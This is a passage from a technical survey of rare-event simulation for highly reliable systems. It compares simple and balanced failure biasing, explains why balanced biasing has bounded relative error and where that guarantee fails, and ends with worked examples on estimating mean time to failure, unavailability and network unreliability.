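To leading order, the system fails in two ways. In the first, an A component fails first, as in nearly every cycle, and B fails before the repair is complete, with probability about ε². In the second, B fails first, with probability about ε²/(4ε) = ε/4, and then one of the four A components fails during the repair, with probability about 4ε. The product is again about ε². Losing all four A components is much less likely, because three more must fail after the first, with probability 3ε × 2ε × ε = 6ε³.

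So π is about 2ε². The system has only five operating states, and solving the linear equations for them gives π = 2ε² + 4.5ε³ plus smaller terms. At ε = 10⁻³ the exact value is 2.0045 × 10⁻⁶.

The sequences "A then B" and "B then A" are the dominant paths, meaning that their probabilities have the lowest power of ε among all paths to system failure. The two forms of biasing, with ρ = ½, treat them very differently:

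| Jump | Original probability | Simple biasing | Balanced biasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure is an A | about 1 | about 1 | 1/2 |
| First failure is B | ε/4 | ε/4 | 1/2 |
| With one A down, B fails next | ε² | ε/6 | 1/4 |
| With one A down, another A fails next | 3ε | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| With B down, an A fails next | 4ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Simple biasing raises the chance of a second failure to one half, but that failure is nearly always another A component. With one A down, the remaining three fail at a combined rate of 3ε and B fails at rate ε², so B accounts for only about ε/3 of the second failures.

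The variance follows from the second moment, to which each path contributes p²/q, where p is its original probability and q its probability under biasing:

| Path | p | q, simple | p²/q, simple | q, balanced | p²/q, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | ε² | ε/6 | 6ε³ | 1/8 | 8ε⁴ |
| B then A | ε² | ε/8 | 8ε³ | 1/4 | 4ε⁴ |
| Four A failures in a row | 6ε³ | 1/8 | 288ε⁶ | 1/128 | 4,608ε⁶ |

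For simple biasing, the leading terms add up to 14ε³. Dividing by π² = 4ε⁴ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance (the square of the relative error) of about 3.5/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. For balanced biasing, the sum is 12ε⁴, so the relative variance approaches 12/4 − 1 = 2.

At ε = 10⁻³, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 50 million runs with crude Monte Carlo, 350,000 with simple biasing and 200 with balanced biasing. Simple biasing needs less than a hundredth as many runs as crude Monte Carlo, even though its relative error is unbounded. However, its output does not show how many runs it needs.

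Suppose an engineer stops after 1,000 runs. Each run follows a dominant path with probability ε/6 + ε/8, or about 0.00029, so there is about a 75% chance that none of the 1,000 does. About 250 of the runs will still end with all four A components down. In about half of these, the four fail in a row, which gives a likelihood ratio of 48ε³. The others include repairs, and their likelihood ratios are so much smaller that they add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is therefore usually near 6 × 10⁻⁹, more than 300 times too low. Its computed relative error is about 8%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 7 × 10⁻⁹.

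In the remaining quarter of experiments, the estimate is too high. One run along "A then B" adds 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the average of 1,000 runs, three times the true probability, and one run along "B then A" adds 8 × 10⁻⁶. With balanced biasing, about 375 of the 1,000 runs follow the dominant paths, and the relative error of the average is 4.5%.

Unequal failure rates do not always ruin simple biasing. Marvin Nakayama gives an example with two pairs of components that fail at rate ε and a single component that fails at rate ε³, where the system is down if either pair or the single component is down (Nakayama, in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators in Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems*). In that system the dominant paths go through the pairs and don't involve the rarely failing component. With ρ = ½, simple biasing has a relative variance of 5.25 in the limit and balanced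 biasing has 8, because balanced biasing spends a third of its failures on a component that hardly matters. (The paper prints a formula, 9/ρ − 1, that would give 17 for balanced biasing. Summing p²/q over the two dominant paths gives 9/(2ρ) − 1.)

### Shahabuddin's framework

Shahabuddin's theorem covers a broad class of systems with finitely many components, and the exponents in the failure rates aᵢε^bᵢ can differ between component types. Earlier mathematical work on such systems had usually given all components the same exponent, which rules out the A-and-B system. One failure may bring down other components at once with some fixed probability, as when a failing processor corrupts a database. The theorem assumes that a single jump never combines failures with repairs and that a repair never breaks a working system.

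According to Nakayama, who restates the framework, Shahabuddin made three further assumptions:

- The system can get from any state to any other. This excludes deadlocks, such as two broken components that each need the other before a technician can repair them.
- Some repair is possible in every state except the fully working one.
- A jump straight from the fully working state to system failure has a rate that shrinks faster than the largest component failure rate. Otherwise system failure would not be rare.

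The second assumption matters most. If a repair is always possible at a fixed rate, then any failure after the first must occur before a repair does, which has probability at most of order ε. A system that postpones repairs until several components are down violates this assumption and can contain high-probability cycles, which are loops of states that the system may repeat many times before it fails or recovers.

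Under these assumptions Shahabuddin proved that

π = a εʳ + smaller terms,

for some constant a > 0 and some r ≥ 1. In the A-and-B system, a = 2 and r = 2. The relative error of crude Monte Carlo therefore grows like ε^(−r/2). With balanced failure biasing, the variance of one run is of order ε²ʳ. Its square root is of the same order as π, so the relative error stays bounded.

### Why balanced biasing works

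Shahabuddin's proof used matrix algebra. Nakayama found a simpler approach. He counted the paths to failure and bounded their probabilities, and the theorem follows from these bounds in a few steps.

A path is a sequence of states that starts with every component working and ends in system failure, without returning to the fully working state in between. Its probability is the product of its jump probabilities, each of which behaves like a constant times a power of ε. The power is 0 for a repair and for the most likely kind of first failure, and at least 1 for every later failure. Each path therefore has a probability of order εᵐ for some m, which we can take to be a whole number. Because of the third assumption, m is at least 1 even for a path that goes straight to system failure. The smallest m is r, and the paths with m = r are dominant.

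Only finitely many paths share the same m. After the first failure, each further failure contributes at least one factor of ε, so a path of order εᵐ contains at most m + 1 failures. If the system has K components, at most K − 1 repairs can follow a failure before the next one, since otherwise every component would be working and the cycle would end. The path therefore has at most (m+1)K jumps. With N possible states, there are at most N^((m+1)K) such paths.

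This makes the less likely paths negligible even though there are infinitely many of them. Nakayama shows that a path of order εᵐ has probability at most w^((m+1)K) εᵐ for small ε, where w is a constant of at least 1. Multiplying by the number of paths gives at most

(wN)^((m+1)K) εᵐ

for all paths of order εᵐ together. Each increase of m by 1 multiplies this bound by (wN)ᴷε. Once ε is small enough for that factor to be below 1, the bounds form a convergent geometric series, and everything beyond m = r adds up to at most order εʳ⁺¹. The finitely many dominant paths supply the main term, aεʳ.

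Balanced biasing gives each possible failure a sampling probability of at least ρ divided by the largest number of failures that any state allows, and it keeps the repairs in their fixed proportions. Every possible jump therefore has a sampling probability of at least δ, for some constant δ > 0 that does not depend on ε. (The jump probabilities of repairs may still vary slightly with ε, which a slightly smaller δ allows for.) A path of order εᵐ has at most (m+1)K jumps, so its sampling probability is at least δ^((m+1)K).

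All that remains is to add up p²/q. For the paths of order εᵐ, the bounds on their number, their original probabilities and their sampling probabilities give a total of at most

N^((m+1)K) × w^(2(m+1)K) ε²ᵐ / δ^((m+1)K) = Cᵐ⁺¹ ε²ᵐ, where C = (Nw²/δ)ᴷ.

Summing over m from r upwards gives another geometric series, and for ε² < 1/C the whole second moment is at most

Cʳ⁺¹ ε²ʳ / (1 − Cε²).

Dividing by π², which is about a²ε²ʳ, cancels the powers of ε. The quotient tends to the constant Cʳ⁺¹/a², so the relative error is bounded.

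The argument can fail for simple biasing, which does not guarantee a constant δ. In the A-and-B system, the sampling probability that B fails next is about ε/6, which falls below any positive constant as ε shrinks. If all failure probabilities are of the same order, their proportions do not approach zero and the argument holds. Shahabuddin proved that simple biasing has bounded relative error for such balanced systems and gave a counterexample showing that it can fail to have this property in unbalanced ones. A constant δ is sufficient but not necessary, as Nakayama's example with the two pairs illustrates. *General Conditions for Bounded Relative Error in Simulations of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* (1996) gives conditions that cover all the failure-biasing methods published by then.

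The constant in the proof is far too large to serve as an estimate of the error. For the A-and-B system, N = 10, K = 5 and δ = ¼, so C is at least 40⁵, or about 10⁸, and Cʳ⁺¹/a² exceeds 10²³. The actual ratio of the second moment to π² is 3.

Nakayama's path counting also shows how far balanced biasing is from the ideal. He proved that, given a system failure, the probability that it happened along a dominant path tends to 1 as ε shrinks. In the A-and-B system, each of the two dominant paths accounts for half of that probability. The zero-variance distribution therefore puts nearly all its probability on these two paths, but balanced biasing with ρ = ½ gives them only 1/8 and 1/4. The rest goes to cycles that end in full repair and to less likely failures, so the method's relative error is bounded but does not vanish.

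Nakayama points out that the average number of jumps in a cycle also stays bounded as ε shrinks, so a work-normalized comparison, which accounts for computing time, gives the same result.

### Experiments on a computing system

Shahabuddin notes that his theory agrees with earlier experiments. In *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (1989; journal version 1992), Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues tested several forms of failure biasing on a model of a large computer. The computer has two sets of processors, two sets of disk controllers and six clusters of four disks. It is down if all the processors or all the controllers in a set are down, or if two disks in the same cluster are down. A single technician picks the next component to repair at random.

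In the balanced version, each set has two processors or two controllers, each of which fails once per 2,000 hours on average, and each disk fails once per 6,000 hours. In the unbalanced version, each processor set has four processors instead of two. Each processor fails once per 1,000 hours, but each controller fails only once per 20,000 hours and each disk once per 60,000 hours. Processors then break far more often than controllers or disks, but the system usually fails because a pair of controllers or disks fails.

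The models have hundreds of thousands of states, so Goyal and colleagues compared their results with tight numerical bounds instead of exact solutions. The table shows the half-widths of their 90% confidence intervals for the mean time to failure, as a percentage of the estimate. The researchers simulated about 100,000 events for each entry in the balanced column and a million for each entry in the unbalanced column.

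| Method | Balanced system | Unbalanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 25.7% | 164.5% |
| Simple failure biasing | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Balanced failure biasing | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Biasing towards types that already have a component down | 2.5% | 5.1% |

A 90% interval has a half-width of 164.5% when the simulation has produced exactly one failure. On the unbalanced system, simple biasing would need about 360 times as many events to match the interval from balanced biasing. This is because the failure rates give less than a 1% chance, when one disk is down, that the next failure is of another disk in the same cluster, and simple biasing preserves that proportion. On the balanced system, balancing has little to correct, and favouring component types that already have a failure helps more.

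Goyal and colleagues tested whether their 90% confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. They repeated their experiments on the balanced system and counted how many intervals for the long-run fraction of time that the system is down contained the numerically computed value. For short crude simulations, only 54% did, and every interval that missed came from a run with no system failures. With importance sampling, the share was mostly close to 90%, but it was only 81% for the longest runs of their most precise method.

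Goyal and colleagues recompiled the programs with higher numerical precision, which changed almost nothing. They then switched to a different random number generator and ran 200 repetitions, and coverage rose to 85%, still significantly below 90%. They never found the cause, but suggested, among other explanations, that biasing towards the most likely failures might miss secondary ones, which would matter only at this level of precision. They would not have known of the problem without a numerical answer for comparison.

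Nakayama later simulated the same kind of computer with different failure rates. Its mean time to failure was 160,900 hours. With a million events, crude simulation estimated 158,800 hours ± 25.8% and balanced biasing estimated 159,500 hours ± 6.2%, at 99% confidence. He also estimated how sensitive the mean time to failure is to each component's failure rate, which helps a designer decide what to improve. For the disks in one cluster, which fail very rarely, the numerical value was −277. Crude simulation gave −712 ± 570%, and balanced biasing gave −274 ± 35%. Under two additional technical assumptions, Nakayama proved that balanced biasing has bounded relative error for the derivative of π with respect to any component's failure rate.

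### From the cycle probability to mean time to failure

Engineers usually want the mean time to failure rather than π itself. Let T be the time until the system first fails, and let τ be the time at which it first returns to the fully working state after a breakdown. If the system fails before τ, the wait is over. If not, which has probability 1 − π, the system starts afresh at τ, and the expected remaining wait is again E[T]. Therefore

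E[T] = E[min(T, τ)] + (1 − π) E[T],

and rearranging gives

E[T] = E[min(T, τ)] / π.

In *On the Estimation of the Mean Time to Failure by Simulation*, Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin (2017) use a system of two components that fail at rate ε each, with repair rate 1. A cycle begins with an average wait of 1/(2ε) for the first failure, followed by 1/(1+ε) until either the repair or the second failure. The second failure comes first with probability π = ε/(1+ε). The formula gives

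E[T] = [1/(2ε) + 1/(1+ε)] × (1+ε)/ε = (1 + 3ε)/(2ε²).

Crude simulation easily estimates the numerator of the ratio, because an ordinary cycle is short and estimating its length does not require observing a rare event. Failure biasing can help with the denominator, which is harder to estimate.

The mean time to failure can also be estimated directly, by running the system until it fails and averaging the times. Without importance sampling, this direct method is about as efficient as the ratio method. Its runs are very long but have a small relative error per run, while the ratio method's cycles are short but rarely end in failure. Glynn and colleagues compared the two on a system of nine components with ε = 0.001. Ten million direct runs took 1,316 units of computing time and ten million cycles took 2.8, but the variance of a cycle-based estimate was so much larger that the work-normalized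 variances were nearly equal, at 4.10 × 10⁵ and 4.23 × 10⁵.

This equivalence no longer holds under failure biasing. In *Variance Reduction in Mean Time to Failure Simulations*, Shahabuddin, Nicola and colleagues (1988) explain that biasing makes the direct method worse, because biased runs end too early and their likelihood ratios, which are below 1, shrink the estimate further. In the two-component system with ρ = ½, the direct estimator even has infinite variance. Each extra cycle in a run halves the run's sampling probability q but hardly changes its original probability p when ε is small. The run's contribution to the second moment, p²/q, therefore nearly doubles with each cycle, and the sum over all run lengths diverges.

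The same paper reports very accurate results with the ratio formula on a system of ten pairs of components and one technician. The system fails when both components of any pair are down. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per component and a repair rate of 1, the exact mean time to failure is 4.999 × 10⁸. Four million events of crude simulation gave 5.26 × 10⁸ ± 3.1 × 10⁸. The researchers then used a tenth of the events to estimate the numerator without biasing and the rest to estimate π with biasing. The biasing favoured pairs that already had a component down. This gave 4.998 × 10⁸ ± 2.1 × 10⁶ at ρ = 0.5 and 5.0002 × 10⁸ ± 3.4 × 10⁴ at ρ = 0.9999.

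Such a high ρ did not always reduce the half-width. At a failure rate of 10⁻³, where the exact answer is 49,257, the half-width fell to 51 at ρ = 0.9 but rose to 243 at ρ = 0.99. The variance estimate also took the longest to settle at very high values of ρ.

### Unavailability

Systems that technicians restart after each failure, such as a bank's computers, have another important measure. The unavailability is the long-run fraction of time that the system is down. If D is the time that it spends down during one cycle, which now lasts until every component works again, then

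unavailability = E[D] / E[cycle length].

Here the numerator, E[D], is the rare-event problem because D is zero in nearly every cycle, while crude simulation is enough for the denominator. But a simulation of E[D] must continue past the first system failure to measure how long the failure lasts.

Goyal and colleagues derived the zero-variance distribution for E[D] in a system of two identical components. Let ε now be the probability that, with one component down, the other fails before the repair. Under the zero-variance distribution, the second failure is certain to happen the first time one component is down. Once the system has failed and a technician has repaired one component, the other repair comes next with probability (1−ε)², close to its original probability of 1 − ε. They therefore recommend biasing failures until the system goes down and then returning to the original probabilities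 for the rest of the cycle. Nicola and colleagues report that the estimates of both unavailability and mean time to failure have bounded relative error when the rare part of the ratio is estimated with balanced biasing and the other part with separate crude simulation.

In the A-and-B system with ε = 10⁻³ and time in hours, an average cycle lasts about 251 hours. Dividing this by π gives a mean time to failure of about 125 million hours. A system failure usually lasts about an hour, until the repair unit finishes its current repair. The mean downtime per cycle is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁶ hours, and the unavailability is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. An engineer who uses simple biasing, stops after 1,000 runs and misses both dominant paths would typically report a mean time to failure of about 42 billion hours.

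## Where bounded relative error misleads, 1996 to 2010

Shahabuddin's theorem covers balanced failure biasing, but engineers who design other schemes need to know whether their relative error is bounded too. In *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations*, Nakayama (1996) gave a test that is applied to one path at a time. He proved a necessary condition for bounded relative error that holds for every importance-sampling scheme, and a necessary and sufficient condition for a class containing all the failure-biasing methods of the time.

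### The condition on each path

Let π again be of order εʳ, and take a path to system failure whose original probability is of order εᵐ. Suppose the scheme samples this path with a probability of order ε^ℓ. The relative error is bounded only if

ℓ ≤ 2(m − r) for every path with r ≤ m < 2r.

The inequality comes from the second moment, to which the path contributes p²/q, which is of order ε^(2m−ℓ). The second moment stays in proportion to π² only if no contribution shrinks more slowly than ε²ʳ, which requires 2m − ℓ ≥ 2r. All contributions are positive and cannot cancel, so a single path that violates the inequality makes the relative error unbounded. Paths with m ≥ 2r need no check as long as the scheme never makes a path much rarer than it was, because then ℓ ≤ m and so 2m − ℓ ≥ m ≥ 2r.

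For a dominant path, m = r and the condition becomes ℓ ≤ 0, so its sampling probability must not vanish. Simple biasing samples the dominant paths of the A-and-B system with probabilities of order ε, which is why it fails there. (Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, print Nakayama's bound as 2m − r. With m = r = 2 that would allow ℓ = 1 and wrongly accept simple biasing on the A-and-B system.)

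Less likely paths can be sampled less often. A path with sampling probability ε^ℓ probably won't appear until about ε^(−ℓ) runs. Before then, the relative error of the average is typically at least of order ε^(ℓ/2). Under Nakayama's condition, this is no smaller than ε^(m−r), the path's share of π. Missing the path therefore shifts the estimate by no more than a standard error, up to constant factors. This rules out estimates that are hundreds of times too low, but the constant factors still allow an error of two or three standard errors, which is enough to ruin a confidence interval.

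### What a confidence interval needs

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate. It is reliable if the sample variance is close to σ² and the average of the runs is close to normally distributed, but bounded relative error does not guarantee either condition.

Bruno Tuffin studied the normal approximation in *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems* (1999). An estimator has bounded normal approximation if

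lim sup E[|Y(ε) − π(ε)|³] / σ³(ε) < ∞ as ε → 0.

The definition is based on the Berry–Esseen theorem. Let β be the ratio in the definition, Fₙ the distribution function of the standardized average of n runs, and Φ that of the normal distribution. Then for every x,

|Fₙ(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ aβ/√n,

where a is a constant that is the same for all distributions. The coverage of a confidence interval, meaning the share of experiments in which it contains the true value, is off by at most twice the largest gap between Fₙ and Φ. If β stays bounded, a given number of runs therefore limits the coverage error however rare the failure is. For a fair coin β is 1. Tuffin and colleagues give a = 0.8 for intervals that use the true σ, so after 10,000 tosses the coverage is off by at most 1.6 percentage points.

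An estimator without this property can still be very accurate. The relative error of the substitute coin, which lands heads with probability 1 − ε, vanishes as ε shrinks, but its β grows like 1/√ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a hundred tosses almost always come up all heads, so the confidence interval has zero width and misses π, but the estimate is wrong by only one part in a million.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues express these requirements in terms of the estimator's moments. An estimator Y has a bounded relative moment of order k if E[Yᵏ]/πᵏ stays bounded as ε shrinks. For k = 2, this is bounded relative error. For k = 3, it is equivalent to bounded normal approximation if σ is of the same order as π. The fourth moment determines how well the sample variance estimates σ².

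The condition on each path follows as before. A path contributes q(p/q)ᵏ = pᵏ/q^(k−1) to the k-th moment, which is of order ε^(km−(k−1)ℓ). Comparing this with πᵏ gives

ℓ ≤ k(m − r)/(k − 1) for every path with r ≤ m < kr.

The factor k/(k − 1) is 2 for the second moment, 3/2 for the third and 4/3 for the fourth, so the limit on ℓ is stricter for higher moments. Suppose r ≥ 2 and the scheme samples a path of order εʳ⁺¹ with a probability of order ε², so ℓ = 2. This path meets the second-moment limit of 2 but exceeds the third-moment limit of 3/2. It contributes order ε³ʳ⁻¹ to the third moment, while π³ is of order ε³ʳ, so the relative third moment grows like 1/ε.

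### A bounded error with unreliable intervals

A small system shows what this does to an actual simulation. It has three components of type A, which each fail at rate ε, and one component C, which fails at rate 10ε³. One repair unit works at rate 1. The system is down if all three A components are down, or if C and at least one A are down. Simple biasing with ρ = ½ treats the main paths as follows:

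| Path | p | q | p²/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2ε² | 1/4 | 16ε⁴ |
| A, then C | 10ε³ | 5ε²/2 | 40ε⁴ |
| C, then A | 10ε³ | 5ε²/3 | 60ε⁴ |

Here r = 2, and both paths through C have m = 3 and ℓ = 2. To leading order π² is 4ε⁴, so the relative variance tends to 116/4 − 1 = 28 and the relative error is bounded, at about 5.3 per run. But 86% of the second moment comes from the two paths through C, and at ε = 10⁻³ only one run in 240,000 follows either one.

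These paths make up about 1% of π. An engineer who stops after 100,000 runs has a 66% chance of seeing neither. The estimate is then centred 1% below the truth with a computed relative error of 0.55%, when the true relative error is 1.67%. Adding up the cases according to how many runs follow these paths gives the approximate coverage of the 95% interval:

| Runs | Chance that no run fails through C | Coverage |
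|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 66% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | 95% |

As the number of runs grows, coverage falls before it rises. With 1,000 runs the interval is so wide that the missing 1% hardly matters, but with 100,000 it is narrow enough to exclude the true value. The same effect might explain the low coverage that Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues found in their longest runs.

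The same problem can distort a comparison of two methods. On this system, balanced biasing samples the path A, A, A with probability 1/32 and has a relative variance of 31, slightly worse than the 28 of simple biasing. But in an experiment of 10,000 runs, the sample variance for simple biasing usually implies a relative variance of about 3, because no run follows a path through C. Simple biasing then looks ten times as efficient as balanced biasing. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that comparing estimators by their sample variances can take a huge number of runs, even if every estimator has bounded relative error, unless the fourth moment is also controlled.

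Balanced biasing avoids the problem in systems that satisfy Shahabuddin's assumptions, because ℓ = 0 for every path and the condition then holds for every k.

### The order of the properties

Tuffin and colleagues introduced a stronger property, bounded relative error of the empirical variance. It requires the sample variance S², as an estimator of σ², to have bounded relative error itself. For n independent runs,

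Var[S²] = (1/n) (E[(Y − π)⁴] − σ⁴(n − 3)/(n − 1)),

so the fourth central moment must stay in proportion to σ⁴.

They combined this with earlier results by Tuffin, who had defined two further properties. The mean is well estimated if the paths that supply the leading term of π keep a sampling probability that does not vanish, and the variance is well estimated if the same holds for the paths that supply the leading term of σ². For highly reliable Markovian systems, each property in this list implies the next:

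1. bounded relative error of the empirical variance
2. bounded normal approximation
3. a well-estimated variance
4. bounded relative error
5. a well-estimated mean

None of the implications can be reversed. Under simple biasing, the system with component C has bounded relative error but not a well-estimated variance, because most of the variance comes from paths that become ever rarer in the simulation. For the A-and-B system, simple biasing does not even give a well-estimated mean.

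Tuffin and colleagues showed that the first two properties are distinct by constructing a system with r = 6 in which simple biasing samples a path of order ε¹⁴ with a probability of order ε¹² (ℓ = 12). This path meets the third-moment condition, which allows ℓ up to 12, but not the fourth-moment condition, which allows ℓ only up to 10⅔. The example matters little in practice because even at ε = 0.1 the path would appear about once in 10¹² runs.

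The proofs cover sampling distributions that meet two conditions. If a failure from a partly broken state has original probability of order εᵈ, its sampling probability must be at least of order εᵈ⁻¹. First failures and repairs must have sampling probabilities at least of their original order. Simple and balanced biasing meet both conditions. L'Ecuyer and colleagues proved their moment conditions for a wider class, which requires only that no jump's sampling probability be of smaller order than its original probability. In that class, a bounded relative moment of order k is equivalent to its logarithmic and work-normalized versions.

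An estimator can have all of these properties and still be slow. Reijsbergen and colleagues ran crude Monte Carlo and balanced biasing for two minutes each on a fault-tolerant database system with over 14 billion states. Crude simulation completed 32 million runs and estimated the unavailability as 1.83 × 10⁻⁸ ± 8.1%. Balanced biasing completed 27,396 runs and gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁸ ± 14.9%, which made crude simulation about three times as efficient. A crude run usually ends with the first repair, but balanced biasing gives failures a total probability of ½, so its runs can go through many breakdowns and repairs before they end. On a control system with 39 component types, balanced biasing was again less precise, with an interval of ±77.8% against ±50.7% for crude simulation.

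### High-probability cycles

Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin argued in 2005 that mathematical analysis is a better way to judge simulation methods than running them on test systems, because test results are hard to extrapolate to other systems. But theorems also apply only to certain systems, and the results above do not cover maintenance policies that postpone repairs, such as sending a technician to a remote site only after two machines there have failed.

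Reijsbergen and colleagues tested such a policy on a system with five components of type D and two of type E. One component of each type is active and the others are spares. The active D fails at rate ε/50 and the active E at rate ε. Each type has its own repair unit, which works at rate 1. The D unit starts only when two D components are down, and then repairs all the failed ones together. The system is down when all components of either type are down.

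To leading order, half of the failure probability comes from cycles that begin with an E failure. An E fails first with probability 50/51, and the second E fails before the repair is complete with probability ε, so these cycles contribute 50ε/51.

The other half comes from cycles that begin with a D failure, which has probability 1/51. This component is not repaired until a second D fails. Until then, the next event is an E failure with probability 50/51 and a D failure with probability 1/51, so E fails 50 times on average before the second D does. Each time, there is a chance of about ε that the other E fails before the first is repaired, which brings the system down. This adds 1/51 × 50 × ε, which is again 50ε/51, for a total of about 1.96ε.

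The loop from the waiting state to an E failure and back is a high-probability cycle, with a probability of about 0.98 that does not shrink with ε. The proof for balanced biasing relies on there being a limit to the number of jumps in a path of order εᵐ. Here a path can go round the loop any number of times and still be of order ε, so infinitely many paths are dominant.

Balanced biasing gives the E failure and the repair a probability of ½ each, so it samples each loop with probability ¼. Every loop multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.98/0.25 ≈ 3.9 and the path's contribution to the second moment by 0.98²/0.25 ≈ 3.8. The contributions grow without limit as the number of loops increases, so the variance is infinite for every small ε. In general, the variance can be finite only if a loop with original probability h has a sampling probability greater than h².

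The output can look stable even when the variance is infinite. With balanced biasing, the probability that a run goes round the loop i times and then fails is 4⁻ⁱ/16, so in 10,000 runs few such failures have more than four or five loops. But each value of i contributes only about 0.02ε to π, and the contributions decline slowly as i increases. A typical experiment therefore includes only about a tenth of the probability of failures that begin with D, and its estimate is near 1.1ε instead of 1.96ε.

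### Juneja and Shahabuddin's remedy

Sandeep Juneja and Perwez Shahabuddin showed in *Fast Simulation of Markov Chains with Small Transition Probabilities* (2001) that many common systems have high-probability cycles and that the existing schemes can have infinite variance for these systems. They developed two techniques that keep variance from building up over the cycles and proved that both have bounded relative error.

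In one of the techniques, the strength of the bias depends on the previous jump. After a rare jump, failures get a total probability of ρ, as in balanced biasing. After a high-probability jump, which might be part of a loop, they get only a small total probability δ. In the example, E failures in the waiting state are high-probability jumps because no repair competes with them, so the repair that follows gets probability 1 − δ instead of ½.

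If the two jumps out of the waiting state also keep their original proportions, the loop's sampling probability is h(1 − δ). This exceeds h² when δ is less than 1 − h, or 1/51 in this system. The value δ = 0.01 that Reijsbergen and colleagues used is small enough. It would be too large if D failed at 1/200 of the rate of E, because 1 − h would then be 1/201. A good choice of δ therefore depends on the system, as Reijsbergen and colleagues also point out. (The formula they print for the scheme splits the two jumps out of the waiting state equally. The loop's probability would then be ½(1 − δ), which is too low at any δ, and their text gives it as δ². Neither value would normally produce estimates as good as the ones they report.)

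They ran each method 10,000 times at each value of ε:

| ε | True value, approximately | Balanced biasing | Juneja–Shahabuddin scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.91 × 10⁻³ | 1.17 × 10⁻³ ± 19.9% | 2.24 × 10⁻³ ± 20.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ ± 19.7% | 1.72 × 10⁻⁵ ± 23.9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ ± 7.0% | 1.92 × 10⁻⁷ ± 23.5% |

The balanced estimates are all about 40% too low, and none of the 95% intervals contains the true value. At ε = 10⁻⁷, the true value is about 20 computed standard errors above the estimate. That row has the narrowest balanced interval, probably because its sample contained fewer loops. A single failure after six loops has a likelihood ratio of about 1,100ε, large enough to widen the interval to ±20%, as in the other two rows.

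The intervals from the Juneja–Shahabuddin scheme all contain the true value, and their relative width hardly changes as π falls by a factor of 10,000, as expected of an estimator with bounded relative error.

### When the way out of the loop is also rare

Reijsbergen and colleagues then made the system harder. The first D still fails at rate ε, as does the active E, but once one D is down the next one fails at rate ε², and there are now three E components. (The paper gives the number of D components as both three and five, which makes almost no difference to π.)

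The probability that a cycle begins with a D failure is ½. The system then goes through about 1/ε failures of E before a second D fails. In each of these, the probability that the other two E components fail before repairs catch up is about ε². Multiplying the three numbers gives π ≈ ε/2.

A typical run to system failure now contains about 1/ε loops, or 100,000 at ε = 10⁻⁵. Each particular number of loops contributes only about ε²/2, and π is of order ε because so many of them add up. A simulation that sees only the first few loops therefore gives an estimate of order ε², and it becomes worse in relative terms as ε shrinks. The results, again from 10,000 runs each, follow this pattern:

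| ε | True value, approximately | Balanced biasing | Juneja–Shahabuddin scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.96 × 10⁻³ | 3.44 × 10⁻⁴ ± 47% | 6.13 × 10⁻³ ± 62% |
| 10⁻³ | 4.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ ± 57% | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ ± 29% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.66 × 10⁻⁸ ± 100% | 1.80 × 10⁻⁶ ± 41% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 58% | 3.65 × 10⁻⁸ ± 80% |

The balanced estimates lie between 3ε² and 7ε². At ε = 10⁻⁵, balanced biasing underestimates the true value by a factor of about 12,000, and the Juneja–Shahabuddin scheme underestimates it by a factor of about 137. At ε = 10⁻³, the Juneja–Shahabuddin scheme gives the narrowest interval in its column, but the true value is nearly three times the interval's upper end.

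This failure does not contradict Juneja and Shahabuddin's theorem, which assumes that from every state some path leads back to the fully working state with a probability that does not vanish. In the first version of the system, the waiting state meets this condition because a second D fails next with probability 1/51. In the harder version that probability is about ε, so the theorem does not apply. The reference values in the table come from Path-ZVA, a method that solves the loops numerically before simulating.

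## Sampling methods for network unreliability, 1986 to 2013

A network whose edges fail independently has no repairs, so a simulation cannot get caught in the loops that defeated balanced failure biasing. Its difficulty is the number of edge states. In *A Comparison of Four Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating the Probability* (1986), George Fishman tested four ways of sampling those states for the two-terminal problem:

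- Dagger sampling makes successive runs negatively correlated. For an edge that fails with probability 0.1, one random number picks a single run out of ten in which that edge is down.
- Sequential destruction and construction remove or add edges in random order and make use of that order.
- The bounds method samples only the states that simple bounds leave undecided.
- The failure-set method samples from a list of cuts, which someone has to compute and store first.

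### Bounds from disjoint paths and cuts

Fishman set out the bounds method in *A Monte Carlo sampling plan for estimating network reliability*, also from 1986. The method needs a lower bound L and an upper bound H on the unreliability U. Paths that share no edges fail independently, as do cuts that share no edges, so both bounds are easy to compute.

In the bridge network, the disjoint paths are {sa, at} and {sb, bt}. The network can be down only if both are broken, so H = (2q − q²)². The disjoint cuts are {sa, sb} and {at, bt}. The network is certainly down if either cut has lost both edges, so L = 1 − (1 − q²)² = 2q² − q⁴. Each run draws a state in which both paths are broken but neither cut is fully down. It returns H if the network is down in that state and L if it works. The average of these values is U, and the variance of one run is

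(H − U)(U − L).

At q = 0.01, L is 1.9999 × 10⁻⁴, H is 3.9601 × 10⁻⁴ and U is 2.0195 × 10⁻⁴, so a single run has a relative error of 9.7%. As q shrinks, the relative variance falls in proportion.

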